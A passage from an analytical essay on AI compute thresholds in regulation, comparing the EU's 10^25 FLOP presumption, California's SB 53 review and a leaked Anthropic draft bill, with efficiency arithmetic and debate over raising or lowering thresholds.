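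Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to a change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. An undated MLex notice, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, mentions plans to brief national governments in September, so the Commission has at least been working on the question. As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25, and no decision to change it appears to be public.

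### Sixfold efficiency and a line that stands still

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that developers get from a given amount of computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that it improves about sixfold a year. If the rate is *r* and a certain level of capability takes *C* operations today, then after *t* years it takes

*C* / *r*^*t*.

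At a sixfold rate, what takes 10^26 FLOP now will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | Time until it takes less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

The exact rate therefore matters less than one might expect. Even at half of Ho and colleagues' rate, a capability that today requires a model above the Californian threshold would be available below the European threshold in a little over two years.

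The same arithmetic shows how much evidence a regulator needs to raise the threshold. Suppose the EU establishes in January 2027 that no model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is dangerous, raises the threshold to that level and plans no review for two years. By January 2029, a developer just below the threshold could build a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP with the methods of 2027. The regulator would therefore have needed evidence in 2027 about models 36 times larger than the ones it tested, some of them larger than any that then existed.

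This is a stronger reason for doubt than the usual problem that null results go out of date. An old study of GPT-4 still holds for GPT-4, but a threshold applies automatically to each new model, even if no one has studied a model like it.

The sixfold figure describes general capability. The compute needed for a particular dangerous skill might fall more slowly, for example if the skill depends on data that few developers have, or much faster if someone finds a good way to train it. Defences may also improve over two years, making today's dangerous abilities less of a concern. The calculation is best read as showing that models below an unchanged threshold become more capable quite quickly, rather than as a forecast for any one danger.

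So if a threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, it should fall over time. The usual argument for raising it assumes that it is meant to single out frontier models instead. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the compute used in the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year until 2030. At that rate, a fixed threshold will cover more and more models trained with far less compute than the largest ones.

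Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, though its scenarios for 2030 ranged from 61 to 528. It concluded that regulators would have to either cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds. It expected only about 11 notable models in 2030 to use more than a tenth as much computation as that year's largest run. A threshold defined as a share of the largest run would thus keep the regulator's workload fairly steady.

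But such a threshold would depend on the companies that use the most compute, and they don't necessarily have the most capable models. If one company trained an inefficient model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27 FLOP and exempt every efficient competitor below it.

Efficiency gains also explain why the band looks harmless to some people and dangerous to others. A model from 2026 can be much stronger than one from 2023 that was trained with the same amount of computation. A regulator that mainly wants to stop burdening older models could exempt models by age, provided their developers don't train them further. This would require evidence only about models that already exist.

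### The case for a cheap first filter

Defenders of a low threshold often reply that it is only the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, not a judgment that every model above it is dangerous. Such a filter is supposed to catch some models that pose no elevated risk. Like a smoke alarm, it is more useful if it sometimes goes off needlessly than if it goes off only after a fire has spread.

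Whether this reply works depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Suppose 100 models are in the band and five are dangerous. A quick screening costs €100,000 per model, and the full set of duties costs €3 million. If crossing the threshold triggers only the screening, and ten models then go on to the full duties, the total cost is €40 million. If crossing it triggers the full duties immediately, the total is €300 million. If the regulator raises the threshold above all 100 models, the companies pay nothing, but the five dangerous models are not examined.

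The European rules are closer to the €300 million version, since all the duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold. The filter argument is therefore a good defence of a low threshold but a weaker defence of the duties the EU attaches to it. A regulator persuaded by both sides could keep the threshold at 10^25 and require less at first, for example a notification and a standard set of test results, before imposing anything else.

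The screening would have to be reliable. If it caught only three of the five dangerous models, the other two would be cleared, which might be worse than not screening them if people relied on the result. A developer seeking release would also have an incentive not to test thoroughly.

The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold makes raising it less risky in Europe than it would be in California. But the Commission would first have to notice a dangerous model. If the threshold moved to 10^26, providers would no longer have to notify it of models between 10^25 and 10^26, and it would learn about them mainly from press releases, its scientific panel or an incident. Raising the threshold for the full duties while keeping the duty to notify at 10^25 would avoid most of this loss of information.

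### Sacks's objection and Anthropic's figures

The same argument arose in Washington in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's existing policy proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this statement and rejects it as a defence.

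The draft treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if the bill limited them to true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he added that the threshold was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that large companies could bear the costs more easily than small ones.

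Sacks is probably right that a fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover many more companies. Heim and Koessler optimistically estimate that this much computation cost about $7 million in 2024, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and computation keeps getting cheaper. But a law can protect start-ups without raising its compute threshold, as SB 53 does with its revenue test.

Other critics thought the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Even a law with a low threshold is lenient if it requires little of the models above it. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite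 part of the draft.

Four days after Sacks's second round of comments, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Many had used far less, according to a post by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that 凤凰网 described in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These models were less than ten times above the proposed line, not a hundred. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed them, and one near Sacks's figure of 10^27 would have missed them by a wide margin.

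*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the disclosure also covers post-training, so the low figures do not come from leaving out reinforcement learning. The post concludes that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters may soon stop working, if they haven't already. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

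If Nesov is right, a 10^26 threshold would still cover the models that worry people most when they first appear. It would miss the next tier, which with sixfold gains could match them within about a year. The disclosure doesn't show that every Claude model was above 10^25, because "far lower" than 10^26 could mean 3 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^24. In the second case, even the European presumption would not apply.

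Anthropic's figures are the best public evidence against raising a threshold to 10^26, because they concern models that were highly capable when released. But they do not show that most models in the band are dangerous, and they come from one unusually successful developer. A less efficient company might need several times as much computation for the same result, so Harbour and a frontier-advancing Claude model could fall in the same band.

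One response is to measure something other than computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, so it would have shown the improvement in Anthropic's models. But Kaplan objects that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Judged by pretraining loss, o1-high would look much like GPT-4o, even though o1-high scores far better on hard science questions.

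### California's yearly review

In its yearly review of SB 53, first due by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department reports to the legislature, which would have to amend the law to change the definitions.

SB 53 lists what the department has to take into account:

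- thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to decide whether a model or developer is covered
- whether outsiders can check the answer

Most of this favours keeping some kind of compute threshold, because a developer can't know a model's test results before the model exists. The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it's hard for outsiders to check. A capability threshold would be easier for them to check if they could run the tests themselves, but it would be more complicated and give less advance notice.

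The stated aim of updating the definition of a frontier model is to make it apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and the listed considerations do not include whether the models covered are harmless. A study showing that some model above 10^26 FLOP gives beginners no uplift would count as recent evidence, but it would not bear directly on that aim. Evidence that the model was far behind its competitors would bear on it directly, much as it does in Europe. Kaplan's disclosure would too, and it gives the department more reason to recommend a lower threshold, or an additional test of capability, than a higher threshold.

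Congress could act first. SB 53 requires the department to align with a federal definition as far as its own purposes allow. If Congress adopted a 10^25 threshold like the one in Anthropic's draft, the department might have to recommend lowering California's threshold tenfold.

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's Article 52 procedure for exempting a single model, so the developer of a harmless model above 10^26 FLOP would have to persuade the state to change the rule for everyone. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. An exemption like the EU's is therefore unlikely there, though that depends on the wording of each state's law.

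Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. But developers have to publish information only about models above the threshold, so the evidence will be lopsided. The state will probably find out if those models are harmless, which would strengthen the case for a higher threshold. It may learn that models below the threshold have become dangerous only through an incident or because a company volunteers the information, as Anthropic did four weeks before the first recommendations were due.
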